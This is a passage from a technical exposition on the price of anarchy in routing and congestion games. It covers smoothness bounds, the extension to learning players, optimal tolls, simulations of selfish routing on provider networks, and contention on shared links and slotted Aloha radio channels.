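To prove this, let E and O be the social costs at equilibrium and at the optimum, and let l and l* be a link's loads in the two cases. If a connection of size w moved to its optimal route, the delay on each link there would be at most a(l + w) + b. By the equilibrium condition, the connection's present delay is no higher than the sum of these. Multiplying by w and adding up over all connections shows that E is at most O plus the sum of a·l·l* over all links. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that sum to √(E·O), so

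E ≤ √(E·O) + O

Dividing by O and writing x for √(E/O) gives x² ≤ x + 1. So x is at most the golden ratio, 1.618, and E/O is at most its square, 2.618. The three-node network reaches this limit if the two connections that start at U have size 1.618 and the other two have size 1.

These limits apply to the total delay, and a single player can do far worse. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias describe a long connection that crosses several stretches in a row, each of which also carries short connections of its own. With ten stretches and nine short connections on each, there are 91 players. Each stretch has one direct link, whose delay equals its load, and nine separate detours, each made of ten such links.

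At the optimum, the long connection is alone on the direct links, the short connections take the detours, and everybody has a delay of 10. Everybody using the direct links is also an equilibrium, because each link then has ten users and a delay of 10, which is no worse than a detour. At this equilibrium, the long connection's delay rises from 10 to 100, while the total delay rises only from 910 to 1,000. With N players and affine latency functions, the ratio of the longest delay at equilibrium to that at the optimum can grow in proportion to √N, but no faster.

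### The smoothness argument

Many proofs of such bounds follow the same few steps. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identified the property of a game that makes these steps work and called it smoothness.

Let s and s* be any two outcomes of a game, C_i(s) the cost of player i in outcome s, and C(s) the social cost, which is the sum of the players' costs. Write (s*_i, s_−i) for the outcome in which player i alone switches to its choice in s* while everybody else keeps their choice in s. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

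Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s)

The sum has one term for each player, taken from the hypothetical outcome in which only that player switches. If the inequality holds for small λ and μ, the players can't harm one another very much.

Now let s be a pure equilibrium and s* the optimum. Then

C(s) = Σ C_i(s)

≤ Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i)

≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s)

The first line is the definition of social cost. The second holds because no player at an equilibrium can reduce its cost by switching alone to its strategy in the optimum. The third is the smoothness inequality. Moving μ·C(s) to the left gives (1 − μ)·C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*), so if μ is less than 1, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

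The proof uses the equilibrium condition only in its second line, and only for one possible switch per player. The smoothness inequality must hold for all outcomes, not only equilibria. This requirement later allows the bound to cover players who never reach an equilibrium.

In games where players maximise value, the inequality is reversed. When each player switches alone to its choice in s*, the sum of the resulting payoffs must be at least λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s), where W is the total value. The same steps then show that every equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimal value. This applies, for example, to Adrian Vetta's utility games, in which players might choose sites for their facilities. Additional sites bring diminishing returns, each player earns at least what it adds to the total value, and the players together earn no more than that total. If additional sites never reduce the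 total value, these games are (1, 1)-smooth, so every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal value.

### Why affine congestion games are smooth

Take a resource with latency function ax + b, with z users in outcome s and y users in outcome s*. If one of those y players switches to its choice in s* alone, it finds at most z + 1 users on the resource, itself included. The resource therefore contributes at most y·(a(z + 1) + b) to the left-hand side of the smoothness inequality. The proof depends on a fact about whole numbers y and z that are at least 0:

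y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

Multiplying by 3 and collecting terms gives 5y² − 3yz − 3y + z² ≥ 0. If y is 0, the left-hand side is z², which is never negative. If y is 1, it is z² − 3z + 2, or (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only when z is strictly between 1 and 2, so never for a whole number. If y is 2 or more, the left-hand side is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals y(11y/4 − 3), which is positive.

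Multiplying the inequality by a, and adding the obvious fact that by ≤ (5/3)by + (1/3)bz, gives

y·(a(z + 1) + b) ≤ (5/3)·(ay + b)y + (1/3)·(az + b)z

The two terms on the right are 5/3 of the resource's total delay in s* and 1/3 of its total delay in s. Summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

Apart from unused resources, the whole-number inequality holds with equality only when y is 1 and z is 1 or 2. These are the loads in the three-player game, where every u resource has one user at both the optimum and the bad equilibrium, and every v resource has one user at the optimum and two at the bad equilibrium. The inequality fails for some fractional loads, such as y = 1 and z = 1.5, so connections of different sizes need other constants. These are about 1.809 and 0.309, and they give a bound of 2.618.

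The argument also covers fluid traffic. A negligible user adds nothing to the load of the link it joins, so z + 1 becomes z. The constants 1 and 1/4 then suffice, and the bound is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. This is the proof from the previous section in different notation.

### Players who randomise, take advice or learn

A bound on pure equilibria is of little use if players don't reach such an equilibrium. Even with affine latency functions, players who improve their routes one at a time can need exponentially many moves, in the number of players, to reach one. With connections of different sizes and steeper latency functions, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Wider notions of equilibrium have weaker requirements.

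In the mixed equilibria of the first section, players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome from a publicly known probability distribution and privately advises each player to play its part. No player can lower its expected cost by ignoring the advice, given what that advice reveals about the others. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide before hearing the advice whether to follow it or commit to one fixed strategy, and no player gains by opting out. Every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

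Roughgarden illustrates the differences with four players who each choose one of six links, numbered 0 to 5, whose delay equals the number of users:

- At a pure equilibrium, the players are on four different links and each has a delay of 1.
- If each player rolls a die to choose a link, this is a mixed equilibrium with an expected delay of 1 + 3/6 = 1.5.
- Suppose a mediator picks three links at random, puts two players on one of them and one on each of the others, and assigns the players at random. The expected delay is again 1.5. A player who knows only its own link expects a delay of 1.5 on any other link too, so this is a correlated equilibrium.
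- Suppose the mediator does the same but uses only links 0, 2 and 4 or links 1, 3 and 5. A player who commits to a fixed link in advance finds it in use half the time, with an expected delay of 2, and empty the other half, with a delay of 1. That averages 1.5, so nobody gains by opting out. But a player sent to link 0 can infer that link 1 is empty and would rather go there. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium and not a correlated one.

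Coarse correlated equilibria matter because they are connected with learning. Suppose the same players repeat a game for many rounds. A player's regret is its average cost per round minus the average cost it would have had with the best single fixed strategy, given what the others did. Play is no-regret if every player's regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. Several simple learning algorithms guarantee that a player's own regret shrinks in this way in any game, however the others behave.

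If all players have vanishing regret, the distribution of outcomes over their past play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The play itself need not settle down, since players who cycle forever through the outcomes in the last example have zero regret.

### The extension theorem

Roughgarden's extension theorem states that the bound λ/(1 − μ) holds for all these notions of equilibrium, with no loss. The proof is the earlier three lines with expected values in place of costs. Let the outcome s be random, drawn from a coarse correlated equilibrium, and let E[·] be the expected value. Then

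E[C(s)] = Σ E[C_i(s)]

≤ Σ E[C_i(s*_i, s_−i)]

≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·E[C(s)]

The second line holds because, by the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can lower their expected cost by committing to the fixed strategy s*_i. The third holds because the smoothness inequality is true for every outcome the mediator might draw, and therefore on average. Rearranging gives the same bound as before. Mixed and correlated equilibria are special cases of coarse correlated equilibria, so the bound applies to them too.

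In repeated play, the second line holds with an added term for the players' regret. Let R be the sum of the players' average regrets per round. The average social cost per round is at most (λ·C(s*) + R)/(1 − μ). With affine latency functions, this is 5/2 times the optimum plus 3R/2, and the 3R/2 term goes to zero as the players learn.

Several of these extensions existed before the general theorem. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, extended both the 5/2 and 2.618 bounds to correlated equilibria. Their earlier paper proved only the 2.618 bound for mixed equilibria of equal players, because it applied the inequality to expected loads, which can be fractions. Applying it to each possible outcome and averaging the results gave 5/2. Avrim Blum and colleagues then proved bounds on the price of anarchy under no-regret play,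 which they called the price of total anarchy.

The smoothness inequality also gives a bound when players switch only if doing so cuts their cost by more than a certain fraction. The second line of the proof then weakens by that fraction. For affine latency functions and players who accept costs up to 10% above what they could get by switching, the bound rises from 2.5 to 5.5/1.9, or about 2.89.

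The fluid model's comparison with doubled traffic carries over when latency functions are affine. An equilibrium then has no more total latency than the optimum for a game with two copies of every player. Awerbuch and colleagues observe that no fixed multiple of the traffic is enough for polynomials of every degree, whereas doubling is enough in the fluid model.

The smoothness bound is harder to extend to players who take turns switching to their best current option. In congestion games, if the player with the most to gain always moves next, all but a limited number of outcomes have a total cost little above the bound, even long before play reaches an equilibrium. The number of exceptions is roughly proportional to the number of players times a logarithm that depends on the starting point.

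Without a potential, this can fail badly. In some of Vetta's utility games with k players, best-response moves reach only outcomes worth 1/k of the optimum, while no-regret players in the same games are guaranteed to average at least about half of it. A bound for learning players therefore depends on how they learn.

### Completeness

Smoothness arguments make little use of the equilibrium condition, but Roughgarden proved that no other proof can give a better bound for congestion games as a class. For any set of latency functions that are never negative and never fall as load grows, the best bound from a smoothness argument equals the worst price of anarchy for pure equilibria in congestion games with those functions.

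The proof constructs the worst game from the smoothness constants. When delay equals load, the smoothness condition for a resource with z users at equilibrium and y at the optimum is y(z + 1) ≤ λy² + μz². Each pair of loads gives one condition on λ and μ. The loads y = 1 and z = 1 give λ + μ ≥ 2, and y = 1 and z = 2 give λ + 4μ ≥ 3. Among the constants that satisfy all the conditions, λ/(1 − μ) is smallest where these two hold with equality, at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

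The same two conditions give the loads for the worst game, which needs one ring of resources with one user each at equilibrium and another with two users each. These are the u and v resources of the three-player game. With only the u resources, the long route at equilibrium and the short route at the optimum both have a delay of 1, so the equilibrium is no worse than the optimum. With only the v resources, a player on the long route has a delay of 4 and could switch to the short route for a delay of 3, so the bad outcome isn't an equilibrium. With both rings, a player's delay is 5 whether it stays or switches, so it has no reason to switch.

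Roughgarden's construction also works this way for other latency functions, using at most two rings. It provides worst-case examples, as Pigou's two links do for fluid traffic. Consequently, in congestion games with a given set of latency functions, the worst-case ratio is the same for pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

### Where smoothness gives a loose bound or none

Completeness holds for the class of all congestion games with given latency functions. In a narrower class, the worst pure equilibrium can be closer to the optimum than any smoothness argument can prove. If each player chooses a single link from the same set of parallel links with affine latency functions, the worst pure equilibrium is only 4/3 times the optimum. But the two coin-tossing computers from the first section are an example of such a game, and their mixed equilibrium has a ratio of 3/2. Smoothness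 bounds also cover mixed equilibria, so no smoothness bound for these games can be below 3/2. Proofs of the 4/3 bound use additional facts about pure equilibria, such as that they minimise the potential.

Some games have no smoothness bound. Suppose players build a network together and a disconnected network has infinite cost for all of them. If one player alone switches to its part of the optimum, the resulting network may well be disconnected. The left-hand side of the smoothness inequality is then infinite, so no constants work. The section on building links covers useful bounds that still hold for the pure equilibria of such games.

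The smoothness bound can be too high even for coarse correlated equilibria. *Distributed control and game design* (2019), a thesis on programmable machines, explains that the bound is exact for average coarse correlated equilibria, in which some players may gain by opting out as long as the players' total gain from opting out isn't positive. The smoothness proof uses only the sum of the players' equilibrium conditions, so it doesn't distinguish such an outcome from one in which no player would gain by opting out.

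For games in which strategies vary continuously, Roughgarden and Florian Schoppmann developed local smoothness, which requires the inequality only for pairs of outcomes that are very close together. It gives exact bounds for large players who can split their traffic between routes, which ordinary smoothness does not. These bounds extend to correlated equilibria but not, in general, to coarse correlated ones.

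Another difficulty arises when players' costs don't add up to the social cost, as when players pay tolls that the planner doesn't count as a loss. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) handles this with a generalised inequality. Writing J_i for what player i pays and C for the social cost, it requires

Σ [J_i(s*_i, s_−i) − J_i(s)] + C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s)

At an equilibrium, no player does better by switching, so the sum on the left is at least 0, and C(s) is again at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. Where the original method also applies, the generalised bound is at least as good.

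Shilov and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted geometric mean when payoffs are in different units. Their multiplicative smoothness condition requires the mean payoff after the solitary switches to be at least W(s*)^λ · W(s)^(1−λ) / Λ, where W(s) is the mean payoff in outcome s and Λ is at least 1. At a pure equilibrium s, W(s) is at least the mean payoff after the switches, so W(s*)/W(s) is at most Λ^(1/λ). Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 changes both sides of the inequality by the same factor, so the bound stays the same.

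### Searching for the worst game

One can also look for the worst game directly, instead of looking for good constants, by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Only two strategies per player matter: the one it plays at the bad equilibrium and the one it plays at the optimum. Each resource has a type, given by its latency function and by which players use it at the equilibrium, the optimum or both. A game is then a list of the amounts of each type, and every player's cost is linear in these amounts.

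An earlier version of *When Smoothness is Not Enough* used a linear program to recover the known exact price of anarchy for affine, quadratic and cubic latency functions. The program sets the total delay at equilibrium to 1, requires that no player gain by switching routes, and minimises the total delay at the optimum. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by that minimum.

A linear program can also include assumptions that ordinary smoothness leaves out. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, add the condition that players clearly prefer their equilibrium choices. Their stability margin is the total extra cost players would bear if each switched alone to its optimal choice, divided by the social cost at equilibrium.

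If the margin is S, the smoothness proof gives a bound of λ/(1 − μ + S). For affine latency functions, the bound falls from 2.5 to 2.17 with a margin of 0.1, and to 1.67 with a margin of 1/3. The linear program gives strictly lower bounds than smoothness for some classes of games and also works with tolls, but its size grows exponentially with the number of players. Hill and colleagues prove that the margin is zero in any game that reaches the worst-case ratio. Every worst case therefore has the indifference found in the three-player game, and bounds like 5/2 are too pessimistic wherever players have a clear preference for their routes.

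### Tolls for indivisible traffic

Marginal-cost tolls make selfish fluid traffic optimal, but they can make the worst equilibrium worse when players send whole connections. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculated that these tolls raise the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3 for affine latency functions. The social cost here includes delay but not tolls.

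An extension of the three-player game shows how this happens. It adds three resources, w1, w2 and w3, which the players use in the same way as v1, v2 and v3. When all players take their short routes, each has a delay of 3. When all take their long routes, each player has one resource to itself and shares each of four others with one other player, for a delay of 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. Without tolls this is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to its short route would have a delay of 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.

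The marginal-cost toll on a resource with x users is x − 1, because each user adds 1 to the delay of each of the x − 1 others. Delay plus toll is therefore 2x − 1. For a player on the long route, this total is 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, and switching to the short route would give 3 + 5 + 5 = 13. Nobody gains by switching, so the toll has created an equilibrium with three times the optimal delay. The toll also makes the optimum an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, but it doesn't ensure that players reach the optimum.

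A flat charge works better in the original three-player game. If every resource carries the same small charge, the long route, which uses three resources, becomes more expensive than the short one, which uses two, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

Paccagnan and colleagues used linear programs to find the best local tolls, which an operator sets on each resource using only that resource's latency function. The table compares the worst-case ratios under these tolls with those under other tolls, for polynomial latency functions with nonnegative coefficients. Global tolls may depend on the whole network and on where each user is going. Constant tolls don't change with the load.

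| Degree | Fluid traffic, no toll | Whole connections, no toll | Global tolls | Best local tolls | Best constant local tolls | Marginal-cost tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2 | 2.012 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 | 5 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 13.00 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.54 | 15 | 15.55 | 18.36 | 57.36 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 267.64 | 52 | 55.45 | 89.41 | 391.00 |

Local tolls do almost as well as the known global ones, although they need much less information and don't have to change when a user picks a new destination. They are also simple to build. The operator calculates one toll for each power of the load and combines these tolls using the coefficients of the latency function. For affine functions, even a constant toll removes about a quarter of the excess over the optimum. All the values in the table also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, so they cover no-regret players.

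Even with the best tolls, the ratio is about 2 for affine functions and far higher for steep ones. In a network of fixed size, the difference from the fluid model disappears as the number of players grows and each becomes small, and marginal-cost tolls become optimal. This does not happen in the table's worst cases, because the network grows with the number of players and no single player becomes negligible.

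## Routing on Internet-like networks

The worst cases in the last two sections depend on combinations of latency functions and traffic that may never occur in a real network, so they do not establish how much selfish routing increases delay on a realistic one. That increase depends on how delay on communication links varies with traffic.

### Queues and spare capacity

Delay on a communication link has two parts. The propagation delay, which is the time a signal takes to travel the link, is fixed. The queueing delay, which is the time a packet spends waiting and being sent, grows with traffic. In the standard model, the M/M/1 queue, packets arrive at random and take random times to send, and the average queueing delay on a link with capacity u and traffic x is 1/(u − x). This delay is twice as long on a half-full link as on an empty one, ten times as long at 90% load and a hundred times as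 long at 99%.

Close to capacity, this function behaves like a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit, as Roughgarden notes. A limit does exist if every link keeps some capacity free. If at least a share s of each link's capacity is unused at equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at most

½(1 + 1/√s)

Pigou's network reaches this limit. Let the variable link have capacity 1 and delay 1/(1 − x), let the constant link have delay 1/s, and let the traffic be 1 − s. All selfish traffic takes the variable link, where the delay is 1/s, so the total delay is (1 − s)/s. Adding a little traffic to that link raises the total delay by 1/(1 − x)² per unit. The total is lowest when this rate equals 1/s, at x = 1 − √s, with the remaining traffic on the constant link. Each link then contributes (1 − √s)/√s, and dividing (1 − s)/s by the sum of the two contributions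 gives the formula. The earlier argument about the excess on each link gives the same limit for every other network, and propagation delay can only lower it.

| Capacity left free on every link | Largest price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 |
| 25% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 2.08 |
| 4% | 3.00 |
| 1% | 5.50 |

Roughgarden's version of the bound assumes that all users together send less traffic than the smallest link can carry, so no link can fill up, whichever routes they choose. A backbone, the core network of a large provider, doesn't meet this assumption because its total traffic far exceeds the capacity of any one link. For the bound to apply there, links must have free capacity at the equilibrium itself, and selfish users have no reason to leave any.

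### Simulations on providers' networks

By 2003, researchers had built systems that let users choose their own routes. In an overlay network, a group of computers relay one another's traffic, so a sender can avoid a slow default path by going through another member. These systems worked well for a small share of the traffic. In *On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2003) calculated what would happen if all the traffic in a provider's network were routed selfishly.

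They used the backbone of one large provider, with about a hundred routers and its real link capacities, as well as published maps of nine other providers and random 100-node networks with an Internet-like structure. They estimated the traffic between the large provider's routers from measurements on its links in three randomly chosen hours of November 2002. On the other maps, they assigned the same demands to random locations. They tried five latency functions, including the M/M/1 queue, and always added propagation delay. They also scaled the traffic so that, if it took the routes with the fewest hops, the load on the busiest link would have ranged from 20% to 200% of its capacity.

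The average delay of selfish traffic was close to the optimum in most cases and never more than 30% above it. It was also lower than under the provider's default routing, because operators choose default routes mainly to prevent overload. On some well-connected networks, selfish traffic had less than half the delay of traffic on the default routes.

In the 2006 journal version, Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the small loss. Providers' networks rarely have a long, high-capacity link next to a short, low-capacity one, as Pigou's network does. Operators also build networks to carry all the traffic after common failures, and links come in only a few sizes, so most links have plenty of spare capacity.

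Users on an overlay control only part of the path, because the provider still decides how traffic gets from one member to the next. Contrary to their expectations, Qiu and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to delay with sensible default routes, even when only a fifth of the nodes belonged to the overlay. It also made little difference whether one overlay minimised everybody's average delay or many overlays competed. When half the traffic kept to the default routes, the selfish half did not noticeably slow it down. With randomly chosen default routes, the selfish traffic halved the delay of the default traffic by moving away from the crowded links.

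### Overloaded links and traffic engineering

Selfish routing gave nearly optimal average delay but loaded some links much more heavily. On the large provider's network, under the lightest traffic, the busiest link was almost full with selfish routing and nearly 90% full with the routing that had the lowest average delay.

Both kinds of routing fill the shortest links because queues on fast links are short. A link of 2.48 gigabits per second, one of the speeds in the simulations, sends a packet of 1,000 bytes in about 3 microseconds. Even at 99% load, the M/M/1 formula gives a delay of only about 0.3 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel 100 kilometres. A long detour to avoid the queue would therefore add more delay than it saved. This also helps to explain why selfish users raise average delay so little, because most of the delay on these routes is propagation, which does not depend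 on what other users do.

Full links are a serious problem for operators, however, and many keep their backbone links well below 50% load to leave room for traffic diverted from failed links. On the map of the provider Exodus, selfish routing loaded the busiest link 40% more than the delay-minimising planner did and 80% more than default routing did. A standard measure of congestion, which rises very steeply as links approach capacity, was more than ten times as high as under either alternative. The price of anarchy on these networks is therefore close to 1 if the social cost is average delay, and much higher if it is congestion. The simulations also let links carry more than their capacity at a finite delay. Real links would drop packets, and average delay does not include that loss.

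Operators regularly adjust their routes to current traffic, a practice called traffic engineering. Selfish users then respond to the new routes, which changes the traffic that the operator planned for. Qiu and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of this on a map of Sprint's network. In one version, the operator used OSPF, a protocol that gives each link a weight and sends traffic along the path with the lowest total weight. Delay and the load on the busiest link could both be considerably higher than with either traffic engineering or selfish routing alone.

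Link weights give an operator very little control over an overlay that covers the whole network. The overlay can use any link that is the default route between its two ends, by relaying traffic through those ends. The operator can prevent this only by raising the link's weight until the default route goes another way, and then the overlay cannot use the link at all. Changing weights can therefore only take capacity away from the overlay, which pushes the selfish traffic onto fewer links.

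In the other version, the operator used MPLS, a technique for splitting the traffic between any two points over several paths in chosen proportions. Congestion then came close to what traffic engineering achieves without selfish traffic, and delay was only slightly higher than with selfish routing alone. This result assumes that the operator knows the traffic exactly, which is difficult when selfish users keep moving it. For large networks, the calculation could involve millions of unknowns, too many for the software of the time.

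### Nearest-exit routing between providers

Most of these simulations covered a single provider. For the journal version, Qiu and colleagues also combined the networks of six American providers and added traffic that ten organisations, including universities and government laboratories, sent in October 2003. The delay was again about the same whether routes were chosen cooperatively or competitively, and lower than under default routing. They describe this test as preliminary, partly because they had to place most of the organisations on the map at random.

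Providers are also selfish. Two providers often exchange traffic in several places. The sender's provider usually hands the traffic over at the exchange point nearest to the sender, and the other provider carries it the rest of the way. This is called nearest-exit or hot-potato routing. According to *Selfish Peering and Routing in the Internet*, the policy is popular because it is simple, requiring a provider to know only its own network, and because it is enforceable.

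Johari and Tsitsiklis (2003) proved in *Routing and Peering in a Competitive Internet* that nearest-exit routing costs at most three times the optimum if the cost of each link is proportional to its traffic. The factor of three is easy to derive when carrying traffic between any two places costs both providers the same. Let a be the cost of carrying a unit of traffic from the sender to the exchange point that a planner would choose, and b the cost from there to the recipient. Carrying the traffic to the nearest exit costs the sender's provider at most a. The other provider could then carry it back to the sender's location and on to the planner's exchange point for at most 2a, and from there to the recipient for b. The total is at most 3a + b, which is no more than 3(a + b).

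Suppose that two providers exchange traffic in one city 1,000 km west of the sender and in another 1,010 km east, and that the recipient lives in the eastern city. The sender's provider carries the traffic 1,000 km west, and the other provider carries it 2,010 km back east. The total is 3,010 km, compared with 1,010 km through the eastern city. If the other provider has the same traffic in the opposite direction, each provider carries traffic a total of 3,010 km instead of 1,010 km. Neither gains if it alone switches to the eastern city, because it would carry its outgoing traffic 10 km farther and only the other provider would carry traffic a shorter distance.

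The bound doesn't cover congestion, because it assumes a fixed cost per unit of traffic. If the receiving provider's costs per kilometre are k times the sending provider's, the same argument gives a limit of 1 + 2k. The providers can reduce the loss by choosing better exchange points, but Johari and Tsitsiklis show that finding the best ones for a given provider is generally NP-complete, so no known algorithm finds them efficiently on every large network.

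### Light and heavy traffic

The price of anarchy on a network also depends on how much traffic it carries. On Pigou's two links, the ratio is 1 when traffic is light, peaks when selfish users start to use the constant-delay link, and then falls back towards 1 as traffic grows.

In *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic for all polynomial latency functions. The result holds for any network and any number of source-destination pairs, provided that traffic between all the pairs grows in proportion. They also calculated how quickly the price of anarchy approaches 1.

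In very light traffic, delays are close to those on an empty network. If each source has a single fastest route to its destination when the network is empty, selfish users and the planner both use only that route, and the ratio is exactly 1. In very heavy traffic, the fixed parts of the delays become negligible next to the terms with the highest powers of traffic. If the latency functions all have the form axᵖ with the same power p, each user adds p + 1 times their own delay to the total, so selfish routing is optimal. Delays proportional to traffic are the case p = 1.

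Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues assume that the latency functions grow at a regular rate, roughly like a power of the traffic. This condition is necessary. They give an example of three parallel links with smooth, convex latency functions whose growth rates keep oscillating however light or heavy the traffic gets. The price of anarchy also oscillates, and stays above a fixed value greater than 1 at every level of traffic.

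Between the two extremes, the ratio often has several peaks. In a model of the roads of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research, it is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour. It then rises before eventually falling steadily back towards 1, and is down to 1.005 at the median traffic of about 360,000 trips per hour. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also report a study of thousands of commuting students in Singapore, which estimated an upper limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 for the city's price of anarchy. These figures are for roads, while Qiu and colleagues' figures for communication networks are based on real maps and partly on real traffic, but with modelled route choices.

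### Choosing between servers

The heavy-traffic result does not apply to queues, because traffic cannot grow without limit on a link or server with a fixed capacity. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (November 2026) studies users who divide their jobs between servers of different speeds, each modelled as an M/M/1 queue. In one example, a fast server handles 8.5 jobs per unit of time and a slow one handles 0.6. When two users each submit 3.25 jobs per unit of time, both send everything to the fast server at equilibrium. A planner would send less than 1% of the jobs to the slow server, and the total delay at equilibrium is 0.396% above the optimum. When each user submits 4 jobs instead, they use both servers, and the total delay is 0.335% above the optimum.

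This loss is so small partly because there are only two users. Each submits half the jobs and so takes account of half the delay that its jobs cause. If the same 8 jobs come from many small users, each ignores that delay, and jobs move to the slow server only until the delays on the two servers are equal. The total delay is then 40% above the optimum. For small users, the loss on these servers is largest at a load of 7.9, where it is 41%. As on Pigou's links, this is the load at which selfish users start to use the slower option. As the load approaches the servers' combined capacity of 9.1, the loss tends to 34%.

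Some loss remains near full capacity because small users leave the same amount of free capacity on every server they use. A planner would leave free capacity in proportion to the square root of each server's speed, since a queue on a fast server delays more jobs. Suppose one server has speed 1, the other m − 1 have speed 1/m², and the total free capacity is 1/(2m). With many small users, the price of anarchy is about 3.3 for ten servers and 29 for a hundred, and it rises without limit as m grows.

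The proposed remedy is a penalty that makes users count delay on faster servers more heavily than delay on slower ones. For users of equal size, the penalty moves jobs towards the slower servers. It reduces total delay only under further conditions, because a large penalty can move too many jobs.

### Routes that are almost the fastest

All of these results assume that users find the fastest routes exactly, but overlays and routers use imperfect, slightly outdated measurements of delay. The limit of about √ε that Cheng and Jiang proved for navigation apps, where ε is the tolerance, also covers these errors.

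Let E be the total delay at equilibrium, and suppose traffic shifts to a nearby pattern, which changes the link delays. Let T be the amount by which the old routing's total delay would fall at the new link delays, and let R be how much more total delay the new routing has than the old one, also at the new link delays. The total delay then falls by T − R. In the earlier example of ten copies of Pigou's network, E is 10. Every variable link becomes faster by 0.1, so T is 1. Each user's route takes 0.1 longer than the route with only variable links, so R is 0.1, and the total delay falls by 0.9.

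For affine functions, R is always at least T²/E. The users' tolerance limits R to ε(E − T), so T²/E is also at most ε(E − T), which limits T to about √ε times E. The total delay falls by T − R, which is smaller still.

Steeper latency functions increase the effect to about √(pε) for polynomials of degree p. At a tolerance of 1%, total delay can fall by at most about 9% for affine functions and about 17% for degree 4. These are worst cases, and total delay also cannot fall below the optimum. In the Sioux Falls model at median traffic, the equilibrium is 0.5% above the optimum, so tolerance could reduce total delay by at most 0.5%.

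## Sending rates, shared channels and queues

In the routing games, the amount of traffic was fixed and each user chose only where to send it. Senders on a network also choose how much to send and when, and on some shared media these choices can destroy nearly all of the value.

### Many senders on one link

Suppose n senders share a link of capacity 1. Each sender picks a rate x, and its payoff is x times the link's unused capacity. If the total rate reaches the capacity, the link fails and every payoff is zero. If the link is an M/M/1 queue, each sender's payoff is its rate divided by the average delay.

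If the others send a total of t, a sender with rate x earns a payoff of x(1 − t − x), which is highest at x = (1 − t)/2. When all n senders choose their rates this way, each sends 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)², for a total payoff of n/(n + 1)². A planner would set the total rate to 1/2, for a total payoff of 1/4. The selfish senders therefore earn a fraction 4n/(n + 1)² of the optimum.

| Senders | Load on the link | Share of the optimum |
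|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | 91% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 4% |

A sender that raises its rate leaves less unused capacity for everyone, and each sender loses in proportion to its own rate. With ten equal senders, the one that raises its rate bears a tenth of the loss, and with a hundred it bears a hundredth. The share of the optimum achieved at equilibrium therefore falls towards zero as more senders join.

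In an even worse equilibrium, everybody sends at the full rate of 1, so nobody earns anything and no sender can change that alone. Strictly speaking, the worst equilibrium reaches a share of 0, and the formula describes the only equilibrium in which the link works.

A fee on traffic can restore the optimum. For ten senders the right fee is 0.45 per unit, which equals the harm that a unit does to the other nine at the optimal load. But after paying it, each sender keeps only 0.0025, compared with 0.0083 in the equilibrium without a fee. As with tolls on Pigou's links, the senders gain only if the operator returns the money.

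### A shared radio channel

Radio stations that share a channel face a harsher version of this problem. Slotted Aloha, a simple protocol for such channels, divides time into slots. A packet gets through if only one station transmits in the slot, but if two or more transmit, all their packets are lost.

If each of n stations transmits with probability 1/n in every slot, the chance that exactly one transmits is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). This is 50% for two stations and 39% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. No other probability gives a higher chance if all the stations use the same one. A scheduler that gave the stations turns would use every slot, so random access wastes at least half of the channel even when the stations cooperate.

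Research on Aloha long assumed that every station follows the protocol. *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information* is an early study of users who choose their own transmission policy and know how many others are contending. It deals with receivers that can decode several packets at once, but the basic problem is easier to see when the receiver can decode only one. A station's packet then gets through only if all the others are silent, which the station cannot control, so transmitting in every slot never lowers its throughput. If all stations do this, every slot has a collision and nothing gets through, yet no station can raise its own throughput by holding back alone.

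One station transmitting all the time while the others stay silent is also an equilibrium. It uses the whole channel, so the price of stability is 1 if only total throughput counts.

A cost for each transmission, such as the energy used, makes stations transmit less often. Suppose a delivered packet is worth 1 and each attempt costs c. If all stations transmit with the same probability at equilibrium, the chance that the others are silent must equal c, since otherwise each station would prefer to transmit always or never. For ten stations, a cost of 0.39 produces a probability of 1/10, which maximises deliveries. At a cost of 0.1, each station transmits in 23% of slots and the channel delivers a packet in only 23% of them. In both cases the total cost of transmitting equals the value of the packets delivered, so the stations gain nothing overall unless the cost is a fee that is returned to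 them.

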